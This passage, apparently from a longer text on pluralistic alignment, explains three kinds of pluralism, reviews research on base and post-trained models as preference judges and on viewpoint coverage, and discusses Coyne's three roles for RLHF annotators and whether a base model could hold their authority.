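A developer who wants an assistant to respect disagreement has to decide what that means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. Suppose users ask whether it is better to rent or buy a home, and 70% of the target population would say buy.

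- A model with distributional pluralism answers as often as the population does, so it recommends buying in 70% of its replies.
- A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable views in each reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts a requested perspective, such as that of someone who moves every year.

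The definitions describe models that answer questions, so a judge can help meet them only indirectly. A base model seems best suited to distributional pluralism, because pretraining rewards it for matching how often writers say things, as Sorensen and colleagues note. But it is trained to match whoever wrote the text, and the same researchers point out that the right target population for a general-purpose assistant is unclear. Standard preference training also doesn't pass the proportions on to the assistant, as the stain example showed. A developer who wanted an assistant to recommend buying 70% of the time would need to train it on the proportions of answers, since a verdict on which answer is better doesn't specify how often to give each.

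A model can also match the preferences of a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people prefer answer A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right. If a developer used this model to judge for one group, its labels would favour the answer that most of the group did not prefer.

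For steerable pluralism, the developer could ask the judge for labels from several perspectives and name the perspective in the assistant's prompt during training. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a named group while relying on stereotypes. They recommend checking whether naming the group brings the model's answers closer to that group's real answers, and including questions on which groups barely differ. Zhou and colleagues ran a related test and found that base models were poor at telling groups' survey answers apart.

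A base model could still have an advantage here because it hasn't been trained in what an assistant should refuse. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models will argue for, found that most were unwilling or unable to present authoritarian views, or views that were economically right-wing but socially liberal. Refusal training probably explains some of this. At least in Meta's models, the range of positions widened steadily from Llama 2 to Llama 4.

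Overton pluralism is the hardest kind for a judge to support without being told to, because how common a view is doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. The judge could follow a written principle of choosing the answer that fairly presents more of the reasonable views, but it would have no balanced answer to reward if both candidates were one-sided. If one of the candidates is balanced, soft labels may help it, because it could win by Borda count as nearly everyone's second choice, like the instructions in the stain example. Hard labels would favour a one-sided answer if most people preferred it to the balanced one.

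### Variety across answers and within them

Early research suggested that post-training reduces distributional pluralism, the match between a model's spread of answers and a population's. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of base and post-trained models with people's answers to international opinion polls. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance from the US public's answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' objection applies to these results too, because a base model that splits its probability evenly among the answer options will look close to any divided public.

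Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that some of the variety across a base model's answers reappeared within single answers from its chat version. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, sampled five answers to each, and used GPT-4 to classify the answers by stance. The base model usually said yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat version was much more consistent and far more likely to present both sides. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, which left more room for a second view.

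On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for useful content that the base model produced and the chat version left out. They found little, since the base model's answers with the most omitted content also tended to be the least helpful. Showing the base model three good question-and-answer pairs made its answers longer and more alike, so some of the change didn't require further training. The study used small models and relied on GPT-4's ratings, but it suggests that less variety between answers doesn't always mean a loss of viewpoints.

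More recent tests suggest that single answers still omit most viewpoints. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 1,208 Americans rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The researchers grouped participants by opinion and counted the share of groups that an answer represented well. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean every group felt represented. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that the answers covered fewer views once the user had revealed an opinion.

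A model that writes balanced answers may not judge in a balanced way. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models as writers, debaters and judges on questions with no consensus answer. The models wrote varied and balanced answers but took sides when judging. For instance, they favoured whichever option saved more lives in a moral dilemma, and they answered "no" when asked whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, although studies conflict. An assistant trained on such a judge's labels could learn to take the same sides.

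### Three roles for annotators

Whether a developer should want soft or hard labels depends on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers may then overrule any label they disagree with. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can hold authority, which gives the designers a reason to act on their decision because of who made it, whether or not it is correct.

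Coyne finds all three roles in published research. The developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and tended to reject applicants whose labels matched their own less than 75% of the time, which fits the role of extending judgment. An Anthropic team let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and relied on the wisdom of the crowd, which fits the role of giving evidence. In a method called jury learning, the user of a classifier decides which groups' judgments determine its output, and in what proportions, which Coyne sees as a grant of authority.

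| Role | Is agreement between annotators a good sign? | Suitable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Yes | Usually hard |
| Evidence about a fact | Yes | Usually hard |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | Not necessarily | Soft |
| Authority | Not necessarily | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a common default |

In the stain example, soft labels are right if the developer wants to know what the population prefers, because they record the 55:45 split. A hard label is appropriate if the developer has already decided that short answers are better and wants the judge to apply that decision.

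A base model can extend its designers' judgment if they write that judgment down. Coyne interprets Constitutional AI as a mixture in which the written principles extend the designers' judgment, while the model draws on evidence from its pretraining text when it applies them. The designers can compare the model's labels with their own, as OpenAI did with labeler applicants, and reject a model that disagrees too often.

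A base model can also give evidence about facts, since Wen and colleagues recovered accurate labels for mathematics and common misconceptions. Its evidence about a community's preferences is weaker, for the same reasons that its survey answers are hard to interpret. That evidence can still be useful alongside a small sample of human labels, as in Wang and Li's regressions.

If the aim is to learn a community's standards, removing annotators who disagree with the designers distorts the result. A developer can make the same mistake with a model judge by trying different prompts until the labels look right, then presenting those labels as evidence of what the public wants.

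### Whether a perfect match would give it authority

Authority is harder to attribute to a base model. According to one argument, even a perfect statistical match with the public wouldn't give a base model authority, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't put anyone in office, because nobody chose the model or consented to it.

However, nobody outside the company chose the human annotators either. Coyne accepts that the public neither elects annotators nor consents to their authority. Coyne bases that authority on two other conditions, that annotators are a random or representative sample of the population and that the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. Designers could also agree to be bound by a base model. If public consent were essential, neither today's annotators nor the model would have authority. Many annotators are hired crowdworkers who meet neither of Coyne's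 conditions.

A better reason to treat the two differently is that random selection gives every member of the public a chance to take part in the decision. Those selected know what they are deciding, and they can ask questions or change their minds. The people who wrote the pretraining text weren't making that decision. Someone who complained on a forum about a chatbot's cheerful tone wasn't voting on how chatbots should speak to everyone, and might have voted differently than the complaint suggests. Even if a model predicted that vote correctly, the person would not have taken part in the decision.

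How much this matters depends on where authority comes from. Coyne lists several sources philosophers have proposed, including consent, fairness, democratic representation and good results. If good results are what count, a model that always reached the same decisions as a representative panel would have about as strong a claim to authority as the panel. It would not have as strong a claim if fairness or representation counts, because nobody takes part in the model's decisions. The argument from consent is therefore too simple, but its conclusion holds on any view that values participation for its own sake.

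People with authority could still delegate work to a base model. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, and a model applies them. Coyne describes the model's role as extending the group's judgment. A group could also examine a sample of a model's labels and vote to accept the rest. The labels' authority would then come from the vote, and the statistical match would be a reason to vote in favour.

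Without such a decision, responsibility stays with the developer, who chose the prompt, the candidate answers, the form of the label and the training method. Coyne warns that developers can appear to pass responsibility to annotators by describing them as independent while keeping control of the process. A developer who calls a base model's labels "the public's preferences" would also appear to pass on responsibility, and there would be no annotators to dispute it.
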